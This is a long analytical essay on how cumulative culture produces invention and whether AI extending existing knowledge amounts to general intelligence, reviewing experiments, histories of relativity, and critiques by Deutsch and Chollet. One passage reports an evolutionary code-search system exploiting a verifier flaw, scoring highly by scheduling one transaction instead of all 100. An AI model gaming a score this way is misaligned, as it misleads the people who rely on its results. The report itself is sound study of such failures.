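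How people are connected also affects what they invent. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* describes an experiment in which groups tried to find the best combination of ingredients for a virtual medicine. Groups whose members could see only some of the others' work did better than groups whose members could see all of it. When everyone can see everything, they tend to adopt the first fairly good recipe and stop looking, so nobody develops a rival recipe that might have supplied what the first one lacked.

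Henrich and Muthukrishna think something like this happened to the electric car. More than a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric. In 1908 Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range, and electric cars almost vanished from American roads for a century. In a less connected world, a few regions might have kept working on them. The example is imperfect, though, because a better electric car also needed better batteries, and much of the work on batteries took place in other industries.

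Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, used people and simple learning programs to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of being in a group. Reasoning was important for producing innovations, but groups made more complex virtual objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected, and when their members could easily learn from each other.

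### Faster wheels, same understanding

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes how researchers who credit culture for human invention and those who credit reasoning have both used the same device, a wheel that rolls down a sloping track. They use it to study whether a design can improve as it passes from person to person if none of them understands it.

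In the original experiment, a wheel rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes with a weight on each, and students in Lille moved the weights in or out to make the wheel reach the bottom sooner. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to spin, and one whose centre of mass starts high up speeds up faster at the start. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed on the settings and results of the last two to the next person. They earned more if they and their successor did well. Afterwards, they predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

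| | First person in chain | Fifth person in chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Correct predictions out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The highest possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so four handovers closed about 70% of the gap. The students' understanding did not improve.

In another 14 chains, each student could also write down a theory of the wheel for the next person. Most theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 read about keeping the weights near the axle, 17 read about the centre of mass, and only six read about both. Students who inherited a theory about one of these factors understood that factor better and the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that could have taught them about the other. The wheels improved at about the same rate as when students passed on only their designs.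 In this task, then, adding explanations didn't help, which is some evidence against the view that communication is powerful mainly because people can explain things to each other.

The reply is that the progress depended on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave. The students tended to keep the centre of mass in the middle or move it to where it would help, rather than choosing settings at random, so they had useful intuitions even if they could not answer the questions. The experimenters agree that these intuitions accelerated progress, though they could not tell where they came from. In 2021 François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding improved along with speed, so the original result may not hold in general.

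Other work also supports a role for reasoning. In a basket-making experiment, *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found that novices could plan and build a usable basket from scratch, and that people working alone could improve theirs over several attempts. The paper attributes this to reasoning about cause and effect. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports that people use the brain network for technical reasoning even while they watch someone else make a tool or teach toolmaking. If so, copying a technique involves some understanding of it, and the contrast between copying and reasoning is less sharp than either side suggests.

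The wheel experiment still shows that a chain of people can improve a design further than its members' explicit understanding would allow. But the conditions were favourable, because the students got an exact score within half a minute of each try and only two variables mattered. A bow-maker has to deal with many more variables and may need a season to find out whether a new bow is better.

### When a wrong idea looks right

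*Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (Saral, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily small improvements can stop adding up. In the experiment, 480 participants fed nine virtual plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients, which cost 2, 6 and 10 units. The best solution was to give each plant one blue nutrient. After six tries, participants wrote advice for the next generation, whose members could see three people's scores and choose one person to learn from.

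Half the participants had only grey plants, and their scores rose by about 17 points per generation. The others had coloured plants, although colour had no effect on what the plants needed. Many of these participants fed blue plants blue nutrients, red plants red nutrients and purple plants a mixture of both. This cost about five times as much as the best solution, and the group's scores did not improve significantly over four generations.

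They copied well, choosing the highest scorer as their teacher 78% of the time, compared with 72% in the grey group. But they tried fewer different things, because matching the colours seemed obviously right, and this left them fewer chances to find something better to copy. Saral and colleagues see the same tendency in folk medicines that resemble the body part they are supposed to cure.

### Patents and simultaneous inventions

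Outside the laboratory, patents are the largest record of how inventions are related. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite an analysis of American patents by Youn and colleagues, who used the patent office's codes for classifying technologies. New codes have become rare, but new combinations of existing codes have kept appearing. This is good evidence that recombination is common. It is weaker evidence of how much is new in each invention, because a system built from existing categories will make almost anything look like a combination of them.

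Winkler and colleagues, whom Henrich and Muthukrishna also cite, linked patents to census records from 1880 to 1940. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, especially where the population was more diverse, as measured by surnames. People with the same surname also patented more if they lived in a more diverse county. Because inventive people may choose to live in such places, the researchers used immigration that had little to do with inventiveness, such as arrivals after a famine abroad or after a new railway line was built near a town.

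Some of what looks like luck in invention may be a matter of timing. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) treats inventing as a search through combinations of components, and finds that the most useful component early on is often not the most useful one later. For example, Wilkinson's boring machine made the accurate cylinders that Watt's steam engine needed, but which would have done little for earlier engines. Inventors who foresee such a change can prepare for it, though it will look like luck to those who do not.

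Simultaneous discovery is the other main argument that inventions depend more on the knowledge available at the time than on individual inventors. *Not by transmission alone* suggests that how often people reinvent something may indicate how easy it is to invent. Calculus and the telephone would then have been fairly easy steps for their time. But this inference is weak, because chance alone can produce many simultaneous discoveries. Suppose that each idea within reach attracts an average of one successful discoverer, and that discoveries happen independently. About 37% of these ideas will have no discoverer, 37% will have one and 26% will have two or more. Simultaneous discoveries would then make up over 40% of all discoveries, yet people would miss more than a third of the ideas within their reach. Individual discoverers could therefore matter a good deal even if simultaneous discoveries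 are common.

The next step may also be getting harder to find. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites economists who report that progress in the applied sciences has slowed despite more scientists and more research funding. If inventions came only from recombining existing parts, having more parts should have made inventing easier.

### Relativity and other revolutions

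Patents cover devices, but the best counterexamples to premise 3 are ideas. At least some scientists seem to have replaced the ideas they inherited instead of extending them.

The psychologist Robert Weisberg doubts that scientific creativity is special. As *Selection Mechanisms Underlying High Impact Biomedical Research* reports, he argues that James Watson and Francis Crick "adopted and extended pre-existing ideas" when they worked out the structure of DNA. That description is fair for DNA, since they took the idea of building models of helical molecules from Linus Pauling and relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray evidence and Erwin Chargaff's measurements of DNA's components. They also knew that the right structure had to fit the measurements.

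Nicolaus Copernicus's theory is a harder case. When he put the sun at the centre in 1543, his system was not clearly better than the ancient earth-centred one at predicting the planets' positions. It also implied that the stars should seem to shift over the year, which nobody observed until the 1830s. The theory's advantage became clear only after Johannes Kepler replaced the circular orbits with ellipses more than 60 years later. In the wheel experiment, a student who kept only the fastest wheels would have thrown out after one try any design that, like Copernicus's theory, needed later changes to show its advantage.

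Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, looks like a small step or a huge one depending on which parts one compares with earlier work. Henrich and Muthukrishna include relative time in their list of inventions made by more than one person, with some justification. Hendrik Lorentz had already published the central equations. Henri Poincaré had described how to set distant clocks by exchanging light signals, and had argued that no experiment could detect absolute motion. But both men kept the ether, the invisible substance through which light waves were thought to travel. Einstein did without it, and derived the equations by assuming that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion and that everyone measures the same speed for light. It follows that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another.

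Einstein's special relativity kept Lorentz's equations nearly unchanged but replaced the ideas of space and time behind them. The two theories made the same predictions, so experiments could not have decided between them. But Einstein's version led to general relativity, his theory of gravity.

General relativity is the weakest example of a discovery that others were about to make. Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and by the end of 1915 he had explained gravity as the curvature of space and time. David Hilbert reached nearly the same equations in the month Einstein finished, but only after hearing him lecture on the problem that summer. Even so, Einstein built the theory in steps. He took the mathematics of curved spaces from work that was decades old, with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann, and the two of them published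 an unsuccessful version in 1913.

Mercury's orbit was one of the few tests Einstein had for his theory of gravity. Each century the orbit turns 43 seconds of arc further than Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein's 1913 version accounted for only 18 of them. He could have counted that version as an improvement on Newton, though it was a dead end in other ways. For most of the eight years he worked on the theory, he had to judge his drafts by whether they agreed with Newton's theory when gravity was weak, conserved energy, and treated all observers alike. He misapplied some of these checks and for a time gave up an approach that turned out to be nearly right.

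If any new idea counts as a combination of old ones, premise 3 doesn't rule anything out. Its defenders could describe all of these examples as recombination followed by a long series of corrections, and it would be hard to prove them wrong. A more informative question is whether each intermediate version worked better than the one before, by some test that people could apply at the time. Steam engines mostly did, but Copernicus's system did not, unless simplicity counts. For relativity, the tests were largely matters of principle that Einstein had to choose for himself.

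The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientific revolutions also change the standards of science, so the two sides disagree about which problems matter and what would count as solving them. Henrich and Muthukrishna's account allows for this, because they think standards of evidence also evolve culturally. Some societies, for instance, treat dreams as evidence. But a learner who copies the most successful person needs a way to measure success. In 1907 Einstein had no such measure, only a reason to think that he could learn something about gravity from falling bodies. In 1915 he could check his final equations against Mercury's orbit, and they accounted for all 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory had left unexplained.

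## The case that extending existing knowledge is enough for general AI

Most experts never have to invent new concepts the way Einstein did with gravity. A family doctor treats patients she has never met, but she chooses from diseases and drugs that other people discovered. An engineer designs a bridge for a new site with standard beams and centuries-old equations. If most skilled work is like this, a machine that could do it in every field would come close to general intelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. They compare machines with well-educated adults, very few of whom invent new concepts.

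This argument also needs only a fairly modest version of premise 4. The machine only has to absorb enough of what people know to make good guesses about what to try next, as long as it can test them. Testing would also help with tacit knowledge. No text can teach someone to break flint, but a robot that measured its own flakes could learn a lot from striking thousands of stones. Whether this is practical depends on how many guesses a problem takes.

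### Twenty steps

Suppose a solution has 20 independent steps, and a machine guesses each one correctly one time in ten. If it can test only the finished solution, it must get all 20 steps right at once, which takes 10^20 tries on average, or about 3,000 years at a billion tries per second. It needs only about ten tries per step, or 200 in total, if it can test each step and keep the correct ones.

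Most real problems probably fall in between, with a test available every few steps. In this table, a try is one guess at all the steps since the last test.

| Steps between tests | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 | 100 billion billion |

Better guesses make long gaps between tests less of a problem. If the machine guessed each step right half the time, it would need about a million tries to get all 20 steps right without intermediate tests, but if it were right nine times in ten, it would need about eight. So premises 4 and 5 support each other, because inherited knowledge improves the guesses, and better guesses let the machine go further between tests. Einstein went years with few good tests of his theory of gravity, so he must have guessed very well.

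Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, prove a general version of this result for language models. They assume that whenever a model's steps so far are correct, its next step is correct with probability at least α. The model's chance of getting all *L* steps right in one attempt may be as low as α^*L*, but with a reliable test after each step, it needs only about 1/α tries per step. The model can also give up when a problem is too hard. In the example, a machine that abandoned the problem after 73 failures on any one step would still finish more than 99% of the time.

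The result also holds for a group of models with different strengths. A proof might begin with calculus, continue with an argument by induction and end with geometry. No single model has to be good at all three, as long as at each step at least one model has probability α of getting it right. This favours a machine with broad knowledge, since it could continue where a specialist would get stuck.

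### What the tests must be able to do

The arithmetic assumes that tests are always right. If a test wrongly rejects half of all correct steps, the machine just needs about 400 tries instead of 200. Accepting wrong steps is much worse, even if it happens rarely. Suppose the test accepts one in every hundred wrong steps. Out of 1,000 guesses, about 100 will be right and 9 will be wrong but pass anyway, so about 92% of the accepted steps will be right. After 20 steps, only about 18% of the solutions will be entirely correct. Balcan and colleagues therefore treat accepting a bad step as the more serious error.

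Balcan and colleagues also need the test to check that each step is useful as well as correct, since a machine could validly add zero to both sides of an equation 20 times without getting closer to a solution. They assume that every correct partial solution can lead to a complete one. This is reasonable for school homework, where a teacher who knows the solution can tell whether a pupil's approach will work. In research, nobody knows the solution yet, and a series of sensible steps may lead to a dead end.

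A machine could learn to do the testing itself, but records of experts' decisions may not be enough to teach it. Balcan and colleagues describe a case in which a model behaves differently after someone wrongly rejects a good step. A perfect expert never makes this mistake, so records of the expert's decisions don't include what the model does afterward. A machine trained only on those records must either reject a large share of good steps or accept more bad ones than a machine whose own decisions were corrected during training. Records can be enough when each problem has only a few correct solutions and the data includes all of them, because the machine's decisions can then be checked against those solutions.

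*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, likewise treats running a program or an experiment as more reliable than a trained model's assessment of a step. It cites a 2023 finding that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That finding is old, but the concern is still reasonable because a model may repeat its original mistake when it checks its own work.

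### When the next step looks worse

Small steps also need a path on which each step looks like an improvement. Suppose a program keeps its records in a long list, and an index would make it a hundred times faster. Halfway through the change, some parts of the program use the list and others use the index, so the program fails every test. A machine that kept only improvements would discard this version and never reach the faster one.

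Developers have built software that works in small steps like these. A language model suggests changes to a program, a verifier scores each new version, and the software builds on the ones that score well. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three such systems, each with the small model GPT-5 mini, on five tasks. Each system made 40 separate runs of 200 rounds per task. On one task, scheduling the work of computers that serve a language model, one system did as well after 60 rounds as after 200. Another system found a better schedule, so the first had not reached the best possible one.

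A different task required the systems to schedule 100 transactions so that they would all finish quickly, but the verifier did not check that a schedule included all 100. Two runs found a program that scheduled only one transaction, and it scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. A search that keeps high-scoring solutions will also keep those that exploit a mistake in the scoring, and more searching makes it more likely to find them.

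The software can get past a rough stretch of the path by keeping several versions going, or by going back to an earlier version and trying another direction, as *PACEvolve* (2026) does. The model can also make several changes before testing them, which takes the number of tries shown in the table. A stretch of ten steps would take 10 billion tries for a model that guesses each step right one time in ten, but only about 1,000 for one that is right half the time. So premise 5 can hold even if the path has rough stretches, as long as they are short enough for the model to get through by guessing.

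Many problems have no exact score, such as how to write a good history of steam power. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), one language model proposed solutions and another judged them, and over many rounds this produced better and more complex work than a single attempt. That is encouraging, but a single attempt is a low standard, and the method risks producing work that appeals to the judge's biases. *Habitats* (2026) goes further and lets a language model propose changes to the scoring rules, because in open-ended fields the difficulty is knowing what to reward. Einstein did something similar when he chose the principles his theory had to satisfy. But the software still needs a way to choose between scoring rules, so it still needs a verifier for the rules.

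### Are existing concepts enough?

Critics of premise 5, such as the physicist David Deutsch, think that the hard part is creating new explanations. One answer is that a machine could get very far before it needed any. Powerful new concepts are rare and often take years to spread, so most work relies on old ones.

*All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, mentions a much stronger version of this answer, that the "convex hull" of existing concepts is enough to start fast, unlimited self-improvement. The convex hull of three points is the triangle between them. Here the term means everything that can be reached by mixing existing concepts. If AI research falls within that range, a machine could use existing concepts to build a better machine, and its successors could make the harder inventions.

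AI research suits this approach. Much of the relevant knowledge is in writing, the inventions are mostly computer code, and a researcher can train a small network and measure how well it predicts text. Some major advances also combined older ideas. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, kept a technique called attention from earlier translation systems and dropped most of the rest. But a small change may still be hard to find, as Watt's separate condenser was. A design that works well in a small network may also work less well in a large one, where testing costs far more. The argument makes it plausible that self-improvement could begin with existing concepts, but gives little reason to think it would be unlimited.

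Another answer to the critics is that a machine could add new concepts one at a time. Suppose it solves many problems about colliding objects. It might notice that the sum of each object's mass times its velocity, taking direction into account, is the same before and after each collision. It could then name this quantity, as physicists did with momentum, and use it as a single step in later solutions. If working out the same result took five steps with no tests in between, the machine from the earlier example would need about 100,000 tries each time without the concept and about ten with it.

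A good concept makes later problems easier, so the machine can test a concept by using it on them. The test is slow because it takes many problems, and the machine must first come up with the concept. The argument is convincing for concepts that summarise a pattern in work the machine is already doing. It is less convincing for a concept like Einstein's relative time, which required giving up an assumption that had worked well.

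### A kindergarten for machines

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, written at Facebook in 2015, Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni planned how to teach a machine new concepts in this way. They made communication a requirement for practical reasons. People need a way to tell the machine what to do, and a machine that mastered language could use most human knowledge because people have written so much of it down. They did not claim that the machine would think in words.

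The three researchers proposed starting the machine in a simulated world of text, which they compared to a kindergarten. A simple program would play the teacher, giving orders and rewarding correct responses. For example, it might order the machine to move and look until it saw an apple. Once the machine had done this, the teacher would tell it that this was called finding an apple. Getting an apple would then mean finding one and picking it up. Later tasks would be harder but need less teaching, because the machine would have more skills to combine, and it would learn faster and faster. The researchers recognized that after a single example, the machine might learn that "find an apple" just meant moving and looking twice, so it would need examples of different lengths.

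In the roadmap, the machine would learn to combine skills before it read ordinary text, but developers of language models did nearly the opposite and started with the text. The success of these models is good evidence for the roadmap's claim that written knowledge is valuable, but not for its lesson plan. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni also complained that the learning methods of 2015 could not store skills in long-term memory and combine them. A decade later, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which suggests that this problem was hard to fix. Without such a memory, a model could work out a useful concept during one task and not have it for the next, unless it kept notes or its developers retrained it.

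### What if language models are a dead end?

The blogger Scott Alexander considers this possibility in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He is replying to people who say that language models can never become general AI, so it will take a new paradigm and must be far away. He disputes only that it must be far away, and leaves open whether they are right about language models.

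Alexander asks how different the new paradigm would have to be. Yann LeCun thinks that general AI may come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He dates the transformer to 2017, nine years ago, so an advance as big as that should take about nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to about 2010, so an advance as big as that should take about 16.

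These are median estimates, and the advance could come much sooner. In a common form of the rule, if *a* years have passed, the chance of waiting at least *t* more is *a*/(*a* + *t*). This gives a 25% chance that the wait is shorter than *a*/3, which is three years for an advance like the transformer and about five for one like deep learning. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough think general AI will take about that long. He believes the advance could come even sooner, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them.

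The same formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3*a* years, which is 27 years in one case and 48 in the other. The estimate also depends heavily on the starting point. Alexander dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to 1967. If general AI needed another advance as basic as that, the middle estimate would be 59 years. He has a fair reason to expect something less drastic, since the brain is itself a neural network and has general intelligence. Still, although the calculation shows that needing a new paradigm doesn't guarantee a long wait, it can't show that the wait will be short.

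Alexander's other argument is about scaling, or training larger models with more computing power. He thinks new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an older method stopped benefiting from it. Language models still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to risk anything else. If they stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried proposals they already had, before progress resumed where it left off. Companies would not have to repeat the years of growth between the transformer and ChatGPT, because they already have the computers.

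This is a good argument that a new method would spread quickly once somebody found it. But "a few months" assumes that one of the existing proposals works, which is hard to reconcile with a middle estimate of nine years for an advance as big as the transformer. Alexander could reply that companies have not been looking very hard. His argument is about when general AI will arrive, and it could be right even if premise 5 is false for every language model, because human researchers could supply the missing step.

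### "No longer alone"

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that general AI already exists, writing that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. According to Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is holding a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human. In one such test, people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The middle level includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the best language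 models had reached the first two levels, and they think it would be unfair to require the third of machines, since nobody requires it of people.

Chen and colleagues' argument depends on defining general intelligence as broad competence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting point, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". In a fuller version that Salvaggio quotes, they require enough breadth and depth of ability, and use clear cases such as humans to decide how much is enough. Under their definition, how the system learned does not matter. Critics object that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner would be more intelligent, other things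 being equal. Anyone who accepts his definition can therefore agree with everything the essay reports about what models can do and still reject its conclusion.

Even as a definition of competence, the essay's is looser than the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, under which a model would lose points for lacking memory no matter how well it did at mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that the essay changes its standard. It begins with what humans can do, but when critics mention the body, it dismisses control of movement as an "anthropocentric" requirement. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that high benchmark scores are not the same as real-world flexibility.

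Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, rejects judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He points out that a large enough table listing a good reply to every possible message would pass any written test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a serious objection to calling a machine intelligent just because it gives the right answers. It is less of a problem for premise 5, because somebody has to know the answers to fill in the table, while a machine that solves open problems gives answers that nobody had.

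Chen and colleagues also accept that current language models do not set their own goals. They compare the models to an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately, but only when asked. Such an oracle might count as generally intelligent by their definition. But it would not extend human knowledge by itself, because people would still have to choose the questions, and in research a good question can be harder to find than its answer.

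## The case that general intelligence needs more than extending existing knowledge

### Libraries, markets and language models

Farrell and colleagues compare language models to markets, among other things, and an oracle that speaks only when asked does have something in common with a market. When a copper mine closes, the price of copper rises, and people who have never heard of the mine start using less copper. The price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know and leaves out nearly all the detail. Nobody thinks this makes the market an intelligent being. On Farrell and colleagues' view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

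Farrell and colleagues can mostly accept the first four premises, but they object to premise 5. They think culture advances only if someone looks at the world, notices that the old ideas don't fit and comes up with better ones, and that large models lack the abilities this takes. They expect the models to be most accurate in situations that are common in the training data and least accurate in new ones, even as the models get larger. They allow that an artificial system could have these abilities one day, since brains have them.

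The best reply also comes from the comparison with markets. Neither markets nor natural selection are agents, yet markets produce prices that nobody knew beforehand, and natural selection produced eyes and wings. So a language model could be a cultural technology and still extend human knowledge, provided that something tests what it produces. Farrell and colleagues come close to accepting this when they suggest that large models could find connections in human knowledge that no person has noticed. Their objection is strongest against a model that has nothing to check its answers against. Their 2025 statement that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" was already an incomplete description of models trained on problems with checkable answers.

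### Drawing a circle without a compass

One of the four, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, had already tested the idea on children. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes imitation from innovation. Imitation can include small generalisations. For example, someone who has used a short ladder to reach a shelf can guess that a longer one will reach a higher shelf. Innovation, in the paper's sense, requires a conclusion that goes well beyond what the person has already seen or heard.

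In the experiment, people had to do a job without the usual tool, such as drawing a circle without a compass. They could choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass, but only the teapot can be used to trace a circle. In a separate task, they picked the object that went best with the compass. The researchers tested 42 children aged three to seven and 30 adults, and gave five language models the same questions in writing. Random guesses would be right about 33% of the time.

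| | Picked the object that goes with the tool | Picked the object that can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 59% |
| Claude | 70% | 58% |
| Flan-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpreted the same results differently. GPT-4 performed closer to the children than the children did to the adults, and nobody treats the gap between children and adults as evidence that children struggle to innovate.

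They then made the task harder, with 20 new problems and two tempting wrong objects in each. Adults chose correctly 86% of the time. GPT-4o scored 85% when the researchers asked it to consider each object before choosing, and about 12 points below people when it had to answer at once. Its answers included using a wig to sweep a floor and an upside-down swimming cap to carry water, while the older GPT-3.5 rejected the wig because it is not a cleaning tool. In a second experiment with nine objects to choose from, people scored 79% and GPT-4o 71%, though the researchers did not ask it to consider each object first. Both GPT models also did very badly at cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler, a problem that 80% of people solved. Gjerde and colleagues suspect that this is hard to learn without ever handling a ruler or a cucumber.

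*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to choose both an object and the part of it that will do the job, such as the sharp tip of a key for opening a sealed box. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but chose both the right object and the right part only 19% of the time. The objects have about seven parts each, so 19% is better than guessing but not impressive.

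However, GPT-5.2 wrote both the tasks and the official answers, and it matched those answers only 18% of the time when it took the test itself. Perhaps it is much easier to invent a problem that the tip of a key can solve than to think of the key when given the problem. Or many of the official answers may be only one of several sensible choices. Qian and colleagues had another model filter out tasks with a better or equally good solution, but they give no scores for people, so the test cannot show that models are worse at this than people are. The original result with children fairly described the models of 2023, but it is now weak evidence that learning from text rules out innovation, because GPT-4o, itself an old model, nearly matched adults on a harder version.

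### Guesses without a fixed goal

Choosing a teapot from a list is very different from explaining why something works, which is what David Deutsch means by thinking. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people reach explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, not by deriving them from data.

Deutsch thinks this is true even of copying. Someone who watches another person make a fire sees a groove cut in a piece of wood and dry kindling gathered to put in it. To do the same with different wood, the learner has to guess what the groove is for. So communication requires the learner to recreate the knowledge. Deutsch even thinks creativity evolved for this purpose, and that people used it for almost nothing else for hundreds of thousands of years. He therefore agrees with much of premises 1 and 2. But he thinks inheriting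 an idea takes the same ability as inventing one. If he is right, a machine that could not do what premise 5 requires would have the text without understanding it, so it could not fully do what premise 4 requires either.

This account of copying is probably too strong. People can follow a food taboo without knowing what it prevents, and the students in Lille built faster wheels without understanding them any better. But neither case shows that people can invent a theory this way.

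His case against machines is mostly about goals. He grants that the quest for understanding is a search through possible ideas, which is close to premise 5. But a chess program searches for checkmate, and every improvement in such programs has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to lead there. A person can decide halfway through a game to play for the most interesting position instead, or invent a new game. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview, he compares thinking to gardening, since gardeners work out what the garden should be while working on it. If he is right, developers who train a system to meet a testable objective are taking the wrong approach, because the system should be able to change its objectives.

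Supporters of premise 5 can answer that a model that proposes solutions and a verifier that rejects the bad ones are already guessing and criticising. Popper's account does not require the guesses to come from any particular source. A fixed test can also produce minds that set their own goals. Natural selection favours only organisms that leave more descendants, yet it produced people who choose goals such as growing a garden. Deutsch could reply that this took billions of years and that nobody knows how to repeat it. That is a good reason to doubt that the method will be quick, but it undermines his claim that the method leads in the wrong direction.

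Deutsch has given two answers about what would change his mind. In the Sana interview, he was waiting for someone to publish a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it. He would not accept any machine's behaviour as a substitute. But Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* reports that in September 2025 Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would count. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* explains that the story matters to him because he sees thinking as mainly a matter of choosing one's motivations.

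The answers are compatible if the theory would be a sign that general AI is coming and the solved problem a sign that it has arrived. Deutsch doesn't expect either from today's systems. He finds language models very useful and thinks they let him write perhaps twice as fast, but he told Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, that they "are not the way to achieve" general AI.

One problem with Altman's test, as Windows Central points out, is that a model could solve quantum gravity without being much good at anything else. The model's story of how it did so is also weak evidence, because a language model can write a convincing account that does not match how it found the answer. People do this too. No human has yet passed the test, so failing it would mean very little.

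In 2022, when Google announced a large language model called PaLM, another sceptic argued on the blog Overcoming Bias that such models babble and do not think together with people. This sceptic set a less demanding test, promising to take notice when the main improvements came from a model talking to itself, or from thinking together on other useful tasks, but expected a long wait. Within about three years, developers were getting large improvements by training models to reason at length before they answered.

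### How much practice did it take?

François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so his objection leaves premises 4 and 5 alone and attacks the conclusion.

His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, turns this into a formula. For a single task, and without its technical weights, it is roughly

score = difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty here means how far the test goes beyond the practice. It is 0 if practice covered everything in the test and approaches 1 if practice is no help. Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge the learner had before practicing. Experience is the useful information in the practice. If the learner fails to learn something from it, the formula counts that information again the next time it appears.

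Suppose a girl and a program both learn a new board game well enough to win nine games in ten. The girl already plays similar games, so her prior knowledge is 0.4. She plays 20 practice games, which count as 0.2 of experience, and then meets many new situations, so the difficulty is 0.6. Her score is 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 1. The program starts with no relevant knowledge and plays a million games. It learns so little from each one that its experience adds up to 4, and it has seen nearly everything in the test, so the difficulty is only 0.1. Its score is 0.1 / 4, or 0.025. With these made-up numbers, two equally good players differ forty-fold in intelligence by this definition. A table listing the best move for every possible position would score zero because no position would be new to it.

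The definition matters in practice wherever data is scarce. When doctors meet a new disease, they may have only 40 patients to learn from, and a system that needs a million examples won't help them. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". It also describes how researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. All the models they tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

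But the formula penalizes language models less than it first appears to, because it counts only relevant prior knowledge. A model that has read millions of pages about law and chemistry could still score very well on a game invented yesterday if it learned the game from one page of rules. Nobody can say, though, how much of what it read was relevant. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles partly to avoid this problem, by using only simple ideas such as shape and number. Measuring human intelligence raises a similar problem, because a child is born with a brain shaped by evolution, and the formula counts whatever that brain already contains.

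In an older podcast, revisited in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet also made the stronger claim that language models are a dead end for general AI. He estimated that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years because the models drew money away from other approaches. The dead-end claim does not follow from the definition, since a network that learns slowly during training might still be a useful part of a system that learns fast afterwards.

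### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In their 2026 reply to the claim that general AI had already arrived, Quattrociocchi and colleagues also reject good performance as proof of intelligence. They appeal to older definitions, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's from 2007, which require a system to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments. They add that developers have strong reasons to train their models on questions like those in a benchmark, which makes a high score less informative.

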